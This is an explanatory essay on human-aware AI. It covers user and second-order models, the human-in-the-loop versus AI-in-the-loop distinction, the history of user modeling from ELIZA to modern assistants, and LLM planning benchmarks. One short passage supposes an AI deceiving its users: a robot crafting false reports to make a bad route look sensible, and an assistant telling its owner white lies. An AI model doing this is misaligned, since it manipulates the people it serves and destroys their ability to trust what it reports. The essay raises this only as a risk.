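# Human-Aware AI and Whether a Human in the Loop Solves the Problem

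## Human-aware AI and the meanings of "in the loop"

Human-aware AI is artificial intelligence that models the people it works with, including what they expect of it, and acts on that model. The term came into use around 2016, when the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence made it a special theme. It overlaps with "human in the loop", an older and looser phrase for any system whose result depends on a person's input during training or use. Researchers disagree about whether including a person simplifies the problem of building intelligent machines or enlarges it. They also disagree about whether a person in the loop makes a capable machine safe.

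Researchers in this area often use the example of a search-and-rescue robot that enters a damaged building after a disaster while a commander directs the operation from outside. Both start with the same map, made before the disaster. In the setting described in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), collapsed walls and doors close some paths and open others, and the robot does not report every change because that would overwhelm a commander who has a whole operation to run. As a result, the commander's map increasingly differs from the robot's.

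*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) works through one such case. The commander's map is out of date. Its best route runs along a corridor and over one last stretch to the goal, but that stretch is now impassable. The map also shows another route as closed by fire, though it is in fact open. The robot's map has both changes, so if the robot takes its best route, it sets off in a direction that looks to the commander like a mistake. When it sends its plan, it could also tell the commander that the last stretch is closed and the other route is open. Or it could take a third passage that both maps show as usable once someone clears the rubble. Clearing it is slow, and this plan is not the best on either map, but it needs no explanation.

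To choose well among these, the robot needs two representations of the commander. A user model is a system's representation of a person's knowledge, goals, abilities or state. Here it might record that the commander wants to reach the injured quickly and has little attention to spare. A second-order model is the system's estimate of what the person believes about the system. Here it covers the commander's beliefs about which map the robot is using, what it can do, and therefore which way it should go. A robot with only the user model could keep its messages short, but it needs the second-order model to work out that the first turn will look wrong to the commander and that two facts are enough to correct that impression.

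An AI can have a good model of its user but a bad second-order model, meaning its model of how the user sees the AI. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, imagine a robot that can perform new, complex maneuvers after a software update. Its co-worker's goals and skills haven't changed, but their picture of the robot is now outdated. A robot that tracks this could introduce the new maneuvers a few at a time and otherwise keep to the old ones, to avoid alarming the co-worker.

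People keep such models of one another without effort. They rely on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others and predict their behavior from them. The best-known test of it in children is the Sally-Anne test, a short puppet play. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" has kept Sally's outdated belief separate from what the child knows to be true. The robot must do the same with the commander, predicting the route the commander expects from the old map while planning its own from the new one.

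The nesting could in principle continue, to what the commander believes the robot believes about the commander, and so on. In *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) note that people rarely reason through many levels in practice, and that most of the systems they surveyed also avoid the deeper nesting.

### What makes a system human-aware

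The definition comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who argued for more work of this kind as president of AAAI, a society of AI researchers. In *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, Kambhampati (2019) describes goal-directed autonomous systems that can interact, collaborate and team with people effectively. This describes an ability without specifying what produces it. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati are more specific in a later book, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024). They write that the system needs at least an approximation of the person's tasks and goals (a user model) and an approximation of the person's model of the system's tasks and goals (a second-order model).

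Applied strictly, that minimum would exclude a good deal of work described as human-aware. Much early research on "human-aware planning" gave the robot a model of the people sharing its workspace so that it could stay out of their way, but no estimate of what they thought of the robot. It seems better to treat human-awareness as a matter of degree, with the second-order model at the more demanding end.

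A good interface does not make an AI system human-aware. The rescue robot's designers could give the commander a clear display of the chosen route, and the robot would still plan without taking the commander into account. Kambhampati argues that the research problems go beyond adding a user interface afterwards, because a model of the person affects nearly every part of the machine, including how it estimates the state of the world, projects the effects of its actions, and decides what to do.

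Receiving human input is not enough either. Freedman (2022), in *AI-HRI Brings New Dimensions to Human-Aware Design for Human-Aware AI*, gives the example of a recommender that matches a person's recent choices to other people's choices. Every recommendation depends on human input, but the system treats the same choices as meaning the same thing for everyone. It does not account for why this person made them, whether from settled taste or a wish to try something new.

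Freedman also complains that Kambhampati's talk and article offer motivation and examples but no formal definition, and shows how hard it is to supply one. Outward behavior alone is not enough to tell whether a system is human-aware; one has to look at what it computes on the way to its answer. Suppose the test were whether a system ever responds differently to identical inputs from two different people. A random number generator would pass, though it takes no account of anybody, while a program that examined each person's situation at length and found no reason to change its answer would fail despite being human-aware.

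### The person's place in the loop

"In the loop" covers very different jobs. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that computer scientists use the phrase both for an annotator who labels training data and for a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring program. The annotator is a kind of trainer. In active learning, for instance, the system selects the examples it is least certain about for a person to label.

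A human in the loop can be a helper who makes up for what the machine cannot do. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an expert takes over a task from the AI model when that is the better choice. Kambhampati writes that much of the early research on human-in-the-loop systems used people as "a crutch" in this way, so that people had to be aware of the AI and its weaknesses when the AI should have been aware of the people.

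A supervisor approves or refuses what the machine proposes, as when a driver must confirm each lane change before the car makes it. A partner does a share of the work. In breast cancer screening, for example, a program flags likely abnormalities on the mammogram, and the radiologist reviews the image, considers the patient's history and decides whether to recommend more tests. The person served is the one the system is meant to help, such as a pupil whose answers determine which exercise a tutoring program sets next.

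One person can hold several of these positions at once. In an example from Baum and Laux, a driver confirms lane changes and can overrule the route the car picks around traffic. But emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to intervene, so the driver can at most adjust the settings beforehand. Someone who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up is both the person served and a labeler, even if they don't think of themselves as one.

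A person's position in the loop changes what they need from a human-aware system. Sreedharan and colleagues observe in their book that people who are debugging a system will put up with explanations in the machine's own terms. A lay observer or a collaborator on a joint task has not put the same effort into understanding the system, and an explanation that suits the engineer may be useless to them.

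The exact arrangement also matters for supervisors. On a widely used scale of automation, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. Baum and Laux argue that these adjacent levels differ in kind. They describe the level 5 supervisor as a gate, because nothing happens without approval, and the level 6 supervisor as a switch, able to redirect a process that otherwise continues. If the supervisor is distracted, the computer waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Baum and Laux reserve "in the loop" for the gate and call the switch "on the loop".

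### Human in the loop or AI in the loop

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that many systems labelled "human in the loop" should be labelled "AI in the loop". They use the second term for systems in which the person decides and the AI supports the decision.

They offer two similar examples. In the first, a system recommends videos, and a person can correct unsuitable recommendations or maliciously promote them. The system takes this feedback into account but decides what to show by optimizing its own objective. In the second, a physician treating a diabetic patient for a knee injury prescribes oral steroids for the pain. An AI system flags the diabetes and suggests that she reconsider. She may reply that the pain is acute and relief matters more, or she may say that the patient never mentioned the diabetes and change the prescription.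 Information passes both ways in both examples, but the video system makes the final decision itself, whereas the physician makes her own and could continue to practice without the AI.

Bias enters at different places. A system that learns from people picks up their prejudices and errors as well as those in its data. Someone may also give it bad advice on purpose, so it has to weigh how credible each adviser is. With AI in the loop, Natarajan and colleagues attribute bias mainly to the model and its data, but add in their closing discussion that the person may also misread the output. A physician might, for example, trust the system only when it agrees with her. Designers of an AI-in-the-loop system therefore have to study how people read its output as well as check the model.

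Evaluation differs too. The usual measures for the video system are accuracy, precision (the share of its picks that are right) and recall (the share of all the right items that it picks). For the physician's assistant, these measures do little to show whether patients fare better. The important test there is to remove a component and see how the whole system performs, including its effect on health outcomes. An evaluator should be ready to find that the physician did just as well without the AI.

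The two types are less separate than their names suggest, and Natarajan and colleagues describe them as nested. Within a physician's work, detecting drug interactions is a human-in-the-loop problem because the task is well understood and can be automated with a person to correct it. Medical diagnosis as a whole is not such a task and needs a person in charge, which makes it an AI-in-the-loop problem. The paper's table of examples makes the same distinction for schools, where automated grading is a human-in-the-loop problem and updating the curriculum is an AI-in-the-loop one.

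Usage remains unsettled, and two careful papers give the same person opposite labels. For Baum and Laux, the physician would be in the loop because no prescription is made without her. A person who corrects video recommendations would only be on the loop, because the videos keep coming regardless, yet Natarajan and colleagues treat this person as a model case of a human in the loop. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) agrees with Natarajan and colleagues. It describes its own system as AI in the loop because the human expert remains the primary actor, and it reserves "human in the loop" for software that works alone and passes on exceptions and doubtful cases. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticizes a typical definition as vague because it requires only that human input enter the decision "at some level". That definition would cover both the physician and a clerk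 who never reads what he signs.

### Two problems a person might solve

Part of the confusion arises because people want a human in the loop for different purposes. One is to make progress on the intelligence problem of how to build a machine that does by itself what takes intelligence in people. Another is to address the safety problem of how to ensure that a capable machine does what people want and that they can correct it. In active learning, the annotator helps the machine improve with fewer examples. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) instead presents people in and on the loop as a means to monitor, control and intervene. Advertising conflates the two purposes. According to *Humanwashing*, claims that a human in the loop automatically brings both oversight and better performance are so common online that they dominate AI-written search summaries on the subject.

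Whether a human in the loop makes an AI system safe is a separate question from whether the machine can solve hard problems itself. A machine that hands every hard case to a human helper may produce excellent combined results without solving any hard case itself. By Kambhampati's account, early researchers feared this kind of "cheating". Someone concerned only with safety need not mind it, since a machine that has to stop and ask is easier to restrain. But a person's presence is not enough to make the system safe. Baum and Laux would not count a supervisor who clicks "approve" on every decision without judgment as an overseer, even if the process cannot continue without that click.

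The two problems sometimes overlap. Sreedharan and colleagues cite early versions of Tesla's driver-assistance system, which seemed to rely on the driver being able to return to full alertness and take over whenever the software could not handle a situation. The system had a human in the loop, but its design was based on a false picture of that human. A better user model might have made the car safer.

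Better models of people can also make a machine more dangerous. The rescue robot uses its estimate of the commander's beliefs to find the two facts worth sending. The same estimate would work just as well for finding a false report that made a bad route look sensible. Kambhampati acknowledges this and gives the example of a personal assistant with a good model of its owner, which could tell white lies to get the owner to eat more healthily.

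## How machines came to model their users

The earliest plans for machines that would work with people took little account of differences between those people. McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed the "advice taker", a program that would solve problems by manipulating sentences in a formal language. He had presented the idea at a symposium in England in November 1958, according to an MIT progress report by McCarthy and Minsky. Programmers at the time gave computers commands, but the advice taker would also accept statements of fact and draw the obvious conclusions, so someone could instruct it while knowing very little about how it worked inside. In the paper's example, the premises include that the speaker is at a desk at home and that the car is at home too. Somebody also has to type in the speaker's goal, which is to be at the airport, as a premise. The program should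 then conclude that the speaker must walk to the car and drive.

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) drew on a study of one user, Licklider himself. In 1957 he recorded what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case, he spent several hours putting six sets of measurements of how noise affects speech intelligibility into a common form, and then needed only a few seconds to compare them. He wanted computers to take over this clerical work, while people set the goals, formed hypotheses, judged the results and handled unlikely situations that no program covered.

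Licklider described the human partner as a noisy, narrow-band device that can reprogram itself when new information comes in. This was a general description of people for engineers to use in designing the machine. He did not propose that the machine keep a record of who was using it.

Licklider also thought the partnership might be temporary. He accepted that machines might outdo the brain in most of its functions in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. That left about five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". On this view, a human in the loop is an interim measure on the way to solving the intelligence problem. Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, remarks with hindsight that the work Licklider cited as evidence of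 rapid progress, including the General Problem Solver program, gave a false impression.

ELIZA showed that people can feel understood by a program that has very little information about them. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explains that the program searched a typed sentence for keywords and applied a rule attached to the most important one. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could find "you" followed later by "me", discard the words before "you", and put the words between the two into a stock question, "What makes you think I hate you". The same rule worked for any verb. When ELIZA found no keyword, it made an empty remark such as "please go on" or returned to something the user had said earlier in a sentence containing "my".

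Weizenbaum's script imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist can plausibly seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. ELIZA's users likewise assumed that the program understood them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, their sense of intimacy persisted even after Weizenbaum explained that it understood nothing. His secretary, who had watched him build it over many months, insisted that he leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Users had formed an elaborate but mistaken model of ELIZA, which had no user model or second-order model of its own.

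*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, and did not set out to invent a chatbot. His plans for a later version included a user model. If a man said that he was not married and later spoke of his wife, the program was meant to tentatively infer that he was widowed or divorced. Weizenbaum also wanted the program to reveal what it had failed to understand, which the therapist script was designed to hide.

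### Stereotypes and plans

Grundy, a program that recommended novels, had a model of its user, which ELIZA lacked. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, compares Grundy's task to that of a librarian who forms an impression of a stranger from a few clues and revises it as they talk. Rich (1983), in *Users are individuals*, later wrote that designers had traditionally worked with a model of one typical user, which is too crude when users vary a lot. Grundy couldn't simply ask people what they were like, because long questionnaires are annoying and people were unreliable judges of themselves in psychological experiments that Rich cites.

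Grundy relied on stereotypes. Each was a set of traits, and each trait had a value and a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. On a scale from -5 to 5, the "sports person" stereotype scored 5 for enjoying thrills, with a confidence rating of 700, and -5 for romance, with a rating of 500. Stereotypes had triggers, such as a male first name, a word the user chose as a self-description, or the fact that the user never watched television. Grundy combined the triggered stereotypes into a profile of the individual. If they gave different values for a numerical trait, it took an average weighted by confidence. It also recorded the reasons for each entry and saved the profile for the user's next visit.

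The reasons were useful when a recommendation failed. In Rich's sample session, a man described himself as Jewish and eccentric, among other things. From "Jewish", Grundy inferred liberal politics and an interest in religious ideas, and it suggested a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun. He turned it down. To find out why, Grundy asked in turn about the depth of the characters, the romance and the politics, until he said he was not interested in the relationship of man to God. Grundy corrected his profile and suggested *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which he had already read and liked.

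Rich tested Grundy on 23 people. When the program used its model of the user, they said they might like 102 of the books it suggested and rejected 39, a success rate of 72 percent. When it picked books at random, they accepted 54 and rejected 60, or 47 percent. This is good evidence that the model was useful, but some of the improvement may have come from how Grundy described the books rather than which ones it chose. In the random condition it also chose at random which features of a book to describe, whereas normally it picked the ones most likely to appeal to that user.

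The stereotypes began as guesses, since Rich had almost no data. Grundy adjusted them as people used it. Its "man" stereotype at first predicted a strong taste for suspense and fast plots. Both values fell considerably during the trial, because the men who tried the program were mostly intellectuals who also read philosophical novels. The revised stereotype described Grundy's users better, but it would not have described men in general.

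Grundy modeled lasting traits, but James Allen and Raymond Perrault wanted a program to recognize what a person was trying to do at that moment. Their paper *Analyzing Intention in Utterances* (1980) is set at the enquiry desk of a railway station, where a traveler asks when the train to Montreal leaves. A good clerk gives the time and also the gate, although the traveler didn't ask for it. The program arrived at the same answer through plan recognition, which means inferring a person's plan from what they say or do. It expected people at the desk to want either to board a train or to meet one, and a question about a departure fits boarding. To board, the traveler has to be at the right gate at the right time. Not knowing the gate is an obstacle, so the program included the gate in its reply.

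The same method can make sense of a fragment such as "the 3:15 train to Windsor?", which doesn't say what the traveler wants to know. It worked partly because people come to a station enquiry desk with a few predictable purposes, whereas someone at an office computer could be doing almost anything.

By the time Kobsa (1993) surveyed the field in *User Modeling*, researchers were modeling users' knowledge, plans and preferences, and had built general-purpose software for maintaining such models. In her 1994 presidential address to AAAI, Barbara Grosz argued that collaboration had to be designed into a system from the start, and that adding a user-modeling component to a finished system was not enough.

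To distinguish collaboration from mere interaction, Grosz used a picture of two mice in a maze, one standing on the other to get over a wall. The picture doesn't show whether they are collaborating, because the upper mouse might have paid the lower one to act as a stepstool. The difference would appear if the climb failed, because a collaborator would help find another way out and a hired mouse would not.

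In Grosz's computer example, a user asks a system to test the connection between two machines, Mars and Saturn. An obedient program would report that Saturn was down. A collaborative one would restart Saturn, run the test and report that it worked. To do this, it must represent the goal it shares with the user and its beliefs about the user, which it must be able to withdraw if they turn out to be wrong. It must also revise its plan while carrying it out, since neither side begins with all the information. Kambhampati acknowledges Grosz's address as a precursor to his own call for human-aware AI.

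### When to interrupt

In the 1990s Microsoft came close to giving millions of people software with a detailed model of its user. *The Lumière Project* (1998), by Eric Horvitz and colleagues, describes the research. The researchers began with Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person operates a system that appears to act by itself. People worked on spreadsheets while experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and sent advice, which the users thought came from the computer. The experts could often work out what someone needed but were seldom certain. Poor advice was harmful because users took it seriously and tried it.

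The Lumiere prototype estimated a user's needs with a Bayesian network, a model that uses probabilities to connect possible causes with the evidence for them. The evidence included pauses, menu browsing that ended without a choice, undone actions, and the words of any typed question. The prototype combined this evidence with a lasting profile of the user's skills to calculate how likely each need was and how likely the user was to want help at all.

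The Office Assistant, the animated paperclip that shipped with Office 97, used only part of this. Microsoft kept Bayesian methods for interpreting typed questions, but dropped the lasting profile and had the assistant consider only the user's most recent actions. Simple rules determined when it appeared with a tip. Kambhampati's slides, *Planning Challenges in Human-Machine Collaboration*, cite the paperclip as proof that AI researchers "are not great at guessing what humans 'like'". That may be fair to the product, but it is weak evidence against user models, because Microsoft had left out the calculation meant to determine whether someone wanted to be interrupted.

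Horvitz set out the logic of that decision in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the machine may take the next step, so the machine needs a rule for when to act. His test case was LookOut, a program that read incoming email and could offer to schedule a meeting mentioned in it.

Let p be the probability that the user wants help. Let c1 be the loss from unwanted help and c2 the loss from withholding help that was wanted. If the machine acts, its expected loss is (1 - p) × c1, because the action does harm only when the user didn't want it. If it waits, its expected loss is p × c2. Acting is the better choice when the first figure is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

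p > c1 / (c1 + c2)

With c1 = 0.8 and c2 = 0.6, the threshold is 0.8 / 1.4, or about 0.57. At p = 0.5, the expected loss is 0.40 from acting and 0.30 from waiting, so the machine should wait. At p = 0.6, the expected loss is 0.32 from acting and 0.36 from waiting, so it should act.

The threshold depends only on the relative size of the two losses. A small icon in the corner of the screen is a minor nuisance, so c1 might be only 0.2, which would lower the threshold to 0.25. For someone rushing to meet a deadline, an interruption does more harm, so the threshold rises. Horvitz also allowed the machine to ask first, which creates two thresholds. The machine does nothing below the lower one, acts above the upper one, and asks in between.

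The arithmetic is easier than finding the numbers to put into it. The machine has to estimate p from behavior such as the user's pauses, and the losses depend on what the user is doing at the time. If its user model were overconfident, the machine would interrupt at the wrong moments even if it followed the rule perfectly. The rule also doesn't need a second-order model, because it doesn't depend on what the user expects the machine to do.

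### Human-aware AI as a program of research

Kambhampati was using the name "human-aware AI" by 2007. His slides reproduce the title of a talk he gave at the University of Washington that November, subtitled "Darned Humans: Can't Live with them. Can't Live without them". In the slides, he complains that AI systems seem to do best either far away from people or in opposition to them, and asks what became of McCarthy's advice taker. In the published version of his AAAI address, he gives the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity as examples of systems that work far from people. His examples of systems that oppose them include Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, and AlphaGo, which beat leading Go players.

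The name gained official recognition about a decade after the talk, with the special theme at the 2016 joint conference. Its tagline asked why anyone would "intentionally design a dystopian future and spend time being paranoid about it". Two reports that year, one from the White House and one from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, called for research on the subject. Kambhampati also points to a special track on human-AI collaboration at AAAI's 2018 conference. He was well placed to promote the idea, as program chair of the 2016 conference and president of AAAI from 2016 to 2018, but interest outlasted his term. *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2023) describes Yolanda Gil's 2020 presidential address on AI systems as partners in scientific research.

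Kambhampati thinks AI researchers had neglected the subject mainly because they worried about diluting the intelligence problem. His slides suggest another reason, that involving people makes the mathematics messier. In the standard planning problem, the planner gets a complete description of the possible actions, the goals and the state of the world, and has to produce a single, final plan. When a person is involved, some of the knowledge is in the person's head and their preferences are uncertain. The planner has to guess what they are doing and keep revising its plan as they do it.

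Progress is also harder to measure. A chess match has a winner, but to find out whether an explanation helps a rescue commander, researchers have to recruit people, get ethical approval and observe what they do. Kambhampati warns engineers against deciding for themselves what kind of support people will prefer, and his group worked with specialists in human teamwork.

By 2007 user modeling had its own journal and conferences, tutoring systems had long kept models of what each student knew, and the robots Kismet and Cog had been built to respond to social cues. "Neglect" is therefore too strong a word for the field as a whole, and Kambhampati makes an exception for tutoring and social robotics. But the systems that made headlines came from planning and game playing, where researchers had largely left work involving people to these neighboring fields.

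### The assistants of 2025 and 2026

Chatbots built on large language models brought user models into everyday use, though often without a separate component called a user model. The most visible part is stored memory. OpenAI introduced it to ChatGPT in 2024 as short notes, such as that the user is a vegetarian, and in April 2025 it let the assistant draw on past conversations as well. According to OpenAI's help pages, users can view and delete the saved notes, but deleting a conversation does not delete a note made from it. Anthropic added memory to its assistant Claude in the autumn of 2025, as a written summary that the user can read and edit. Both resemble the profile that Grundy saved between visits, except that the user sees no confidence ratings.

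An assistant also adapts to the conversation in progress. The model receives the earlier messages along with each new one, so a remark about an exam next week can affect its advice an hour later, even if the assistant saves nothing to its stored memory.

A less visible user model forms inside the language model itself. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of an openly available Meta model and could read off the user's apparent age, gender, education and economic status. When they altered this internal representation, the answers changed to suit the new imagined user, which is evidence that the model was using the representation. Clearing an assistant's stored memories would not stop it from making such inferences in the next conversation.

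Language models can accurately infer personal details, such as location and income, from what people write. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave models Reddit comments and asked them to guess such details about the people who posted them. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 percent of the time. Keeping track of a person over months appears to be harder. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), by Bowen Jiang and colleagues, tested models on simulated users whose preferences changed over as many as 60 sessions. Asked to pick the reply that fitted the user's current situation, leading models of early 2025 were right only about half the time. The result shows a type of error to look for but not how often today's assistants make it, because newer models have replaced those tested and simulated users may be more or less consistent than real ones.

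In January 2026, Google introduced Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's email, photos and search history, and described another type of error it could make. Hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead the assistant to infer that the user loves golf, when the user is there out of love for a son who plays. Google advises users to tell Gemini when it makes this mistake, whereas Grundy went through its reasons after a failed recommendation and asked the user about them.

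## The view that a human in the loop dilutes the problem

In his 2018 presidential address, Kambhampati presented the main objection to his own field, that a human in the loop dilutes the AI problem, on a slide headed "But isn't this cheating?" His best-known example is the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1770. Audiences saw clockwork behind its cabinet doors, but a strong player hidden inside chose the moves and worked the figure's arm. Kambhampati also cites an example from AI research, some early mixed-initiative planners whose users helped the program search for a plan by manipulating the search queue.

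A planner of this kind extends unfinished plans one action at a time, and the queue is the list of plans still to be extended. Suppose the right plan has 12 steps and the planner has three possible actions at each step. A planner that tries every sequence has 3^12, or 531,441, to search. If the user moves the right unfinished plan to the front of the queue at each of the first six steps, only 3^6, or 729, sequences remain. The machine still carries out nearly all the operations, but the user's six choices have removed more than 99.8 percent of the search.

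The Turk's operator was part of a fraud, while the planner's users worked openly. The objection applies to both because it concerns what a success proves, whether or not anyone hides the helper.

### What the objection claims

People who hold this view can accept that humans and machines often do better together. Solving the intelligence problem requires a machine that succeeds by itself, so a joint success counts towards solving it only if the machine did the difficult part. The result alone doesn't show whether it did, just as a spectator at one of the Turk's games could see good chess but couldn't tell from the moves who had chosen them. Human help may also slow progress, because builders have less reason to fix a machine's failures when a person reliably makes up for them. Reported results could then improve every year while the machines became no more capable.

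One reply is that many engineers are not trying to solve the intelligence problem. The builders of a rescue robot want it to reach injured people, and they need not care whether the commander supplied half the plan. This is a good reason to build such robots, but the objection still applies to anyone who cites the robots' success as progress on the intelligence problem.

The objection that a human in the loop dilutes the problem applies when a person does the part of the job that the machine is supposed to do. It is too broad if it covers every system that involves people. Each of the Turk's chess games involved two people, a player hidden in the cabinet and an opponent across the board. The hidden player did the machine's job of choosing moves, but the opponent was part of the problem of playing chess, and nobody would say that the opponent's presence diluted it. A pupil is likewise part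 of the problem for a tutoring program, which cannot teach without one.

The same person can both set the problem and solve part of it. A rescue commander sets the problem by telling the robot which building matters most, but solves part of it by telling the robot which corridor to take, at least if route-finding is the ability in question.

"By itself" also has to refer to a particular period. People wrote the text that language models learn from and labeled many of the examples that other systems learn from. If such help counted, no trained system would ever have succeeded by itself. The objection makes more sense when it is limited to help that people give while the machine is working on the task.

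### Clever Hans and repeated prompting

People can easily give this kind of help without noticing. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse succeeded only when it could see a questioner who knew the answer. Without meaning to cheat, its owner and other questioners tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when the horse reached it, which was its cue to stop.

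In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati argued that people were doing the same with language models. Someone asks for a plan, sees a mistake, and prompts the model to try again, repeating this until the plan is correct. Kambhampati argues that the model is only guessing, while the person, who can tell right answers from wrong ones, is steering it. He gives the person both the credit and the blame for the result.

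Even a prompt with no information about the mistake can have a large effect. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of guessing correctly on each independent attempt, and a person who knows the answer replies only "try again" after each wrong one, for up to ten attempts in all. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. The person contributed the knowledge of when to stop, and the model is no better at the task than before.

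That improvement disappears when the person doesn't know the answer, which is often why people consult a model. Kambhampati suggests asking three things about any such exchange: whether a person or a program writes the prompts, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or only ask for another attempt.

People can also help by reading generously. Kambhampati observes that many published claims about planning concerned outlines that nobody intended to carry out as written, such as a plan for a wedding. A reader fills in missing steps and overlooks conflicts between steps. He mentions buyers of travel guides taken mostly from language models, who discovered the errors when they tried to use the guides.

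Kambhampati raised the cheating objection in order to answer it, but five years later he was using its central point against other researchers. The two positions are compatible because research on human-aware AI can include people for good reasons, while a claim about what a model can do alone still needs evidence gathered without human help.

### The planning tests

His group had begun collecting such evidence in 2022. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), a version of that work, tested models alone and as a source of suggestions, either for a conventional planning program or for people. The tasks came from Blocksworld, a standard test in which a robot arm must rearrange colored blocks into a given stack. The arm can move only one block at a time and cannot pick up a block with another on top. The tasks had at most five blocks.

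The best model tested alone, a version of GPT-3, solved 41 of 600 tasks, or about 7 percent. People who received its plans as suggestions solved 18 of 22, or 82 percent. People without suggestions solved 17 of 23, or 74 percent, and with such small groups the difference could easily be chance. Nearly all of the joint success was due to the people, so the 82 percent figure on its own could make the model look like a more capable assistant than it was.

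The planning program could repair all 600 of the model's plans. To estimate how much of the work the program did, Valmeekam and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn each of the model's plans into the final one. The average was about 7 edits for final plans of about 12 steps, so more than half of the finished plan may have come from the program.

Later that year, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-4 in a revised *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. Without an example to follow, it solved 210 of the 600 tasks, or 35 percent. They then disguised the names, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". Such changes don't affect a conventional planner, because the rules stay the same. GPT-4 solved one task with the disguised names and none with random strings as names. This suggested that it had relied on familiar words more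 than on the rules.

To test the effect of feedback without the Clever Hans problem, the researchers replaced the person with an automatic verifier. The program checked each plan and told GPT-4 which step had failed, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 corrected 41 of 50 Blocksworld plans it had previously got wrong, in fewer than four rounds on average. If those 50 were typical, GPT-4 with the verifier would have solved nearly nine tasks in ten, compared with about one in three for GPT-4 alone. When the names were disguised, GPT-4 corrected only 5 of 50 plans with feedback.

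A program can't give unconscious cues, but this one did supply knowledge about the problem, so the result should be credited to the model and the program together. Letting the model check its own plans would remove that outside knowledge. In the column's revised version, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati reports that self-checking made performance worse in his laboratory's studies, because the models of the time approved bad answers and rejected good ones.

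Valmeekam and colleagues also tried starting the planning program from a GPT-4 plan, a random plan of the same length, or nothing. On ordinary Blocksworld, it needed about 9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, 16 from nothing and 20 from a random plan. GPT-4's plans therefore helped, even though most of them were wrong. When the names were disguised, its plans saved no steps compared with starting from nothing.

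The models' performance on their own soon changed. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, on the same 600 tasks. The model solved 97.8 percent with ordinary names and 37.3 percent with random ones, but did much worse on larger problems.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder tasks, some with hundreds of blocks. They wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains so that the models could not have seen the solutions. The models had no tools and got no feedback from the verifier that checked every plan. In results extended in 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The strongest conventional planner, a winner of the 2023 planning competition, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. When the tasks used random names, Gemini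 solved 231.

| Model | Tasks | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600 small Blocksworld tasks | 35% | 0% |
| o1-preview | The same 600 tasks | 98% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 360 harder tasks in eight domains | 57% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same 360 tasks | 68% | 64% |

Nobody reacted to these models' answers, so they did not get the kind of help Clever Hans got. Each prompt did contain two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, but this advice was the same for every task and could not point to a particular solution.

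Memory may account for some of the result with random names. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the eight domains from their structure. But in the four that it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with the original names, so memory is unlikely to be the main explanation. The conventional planners still used far less computing power, and they guarantee that their plans are valid, which a language model does not.

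Other recent models depend more on names or outside help. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, found that Gemini 3 Flash alone solved 97 percent of Blocksworld tasks with disguised names, while GPT-5.4 alone solved 33 percent. GPT-5.4 reached 100 percent when it translated each task into a formal language and left the search to a planning program. They graded these answers with a language model, which is less reliable than a verifier. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, used a verifier and saw a language model's success on small Blocksworld tasks fall from 67.5 to 40 percent as they replaced more of the names.

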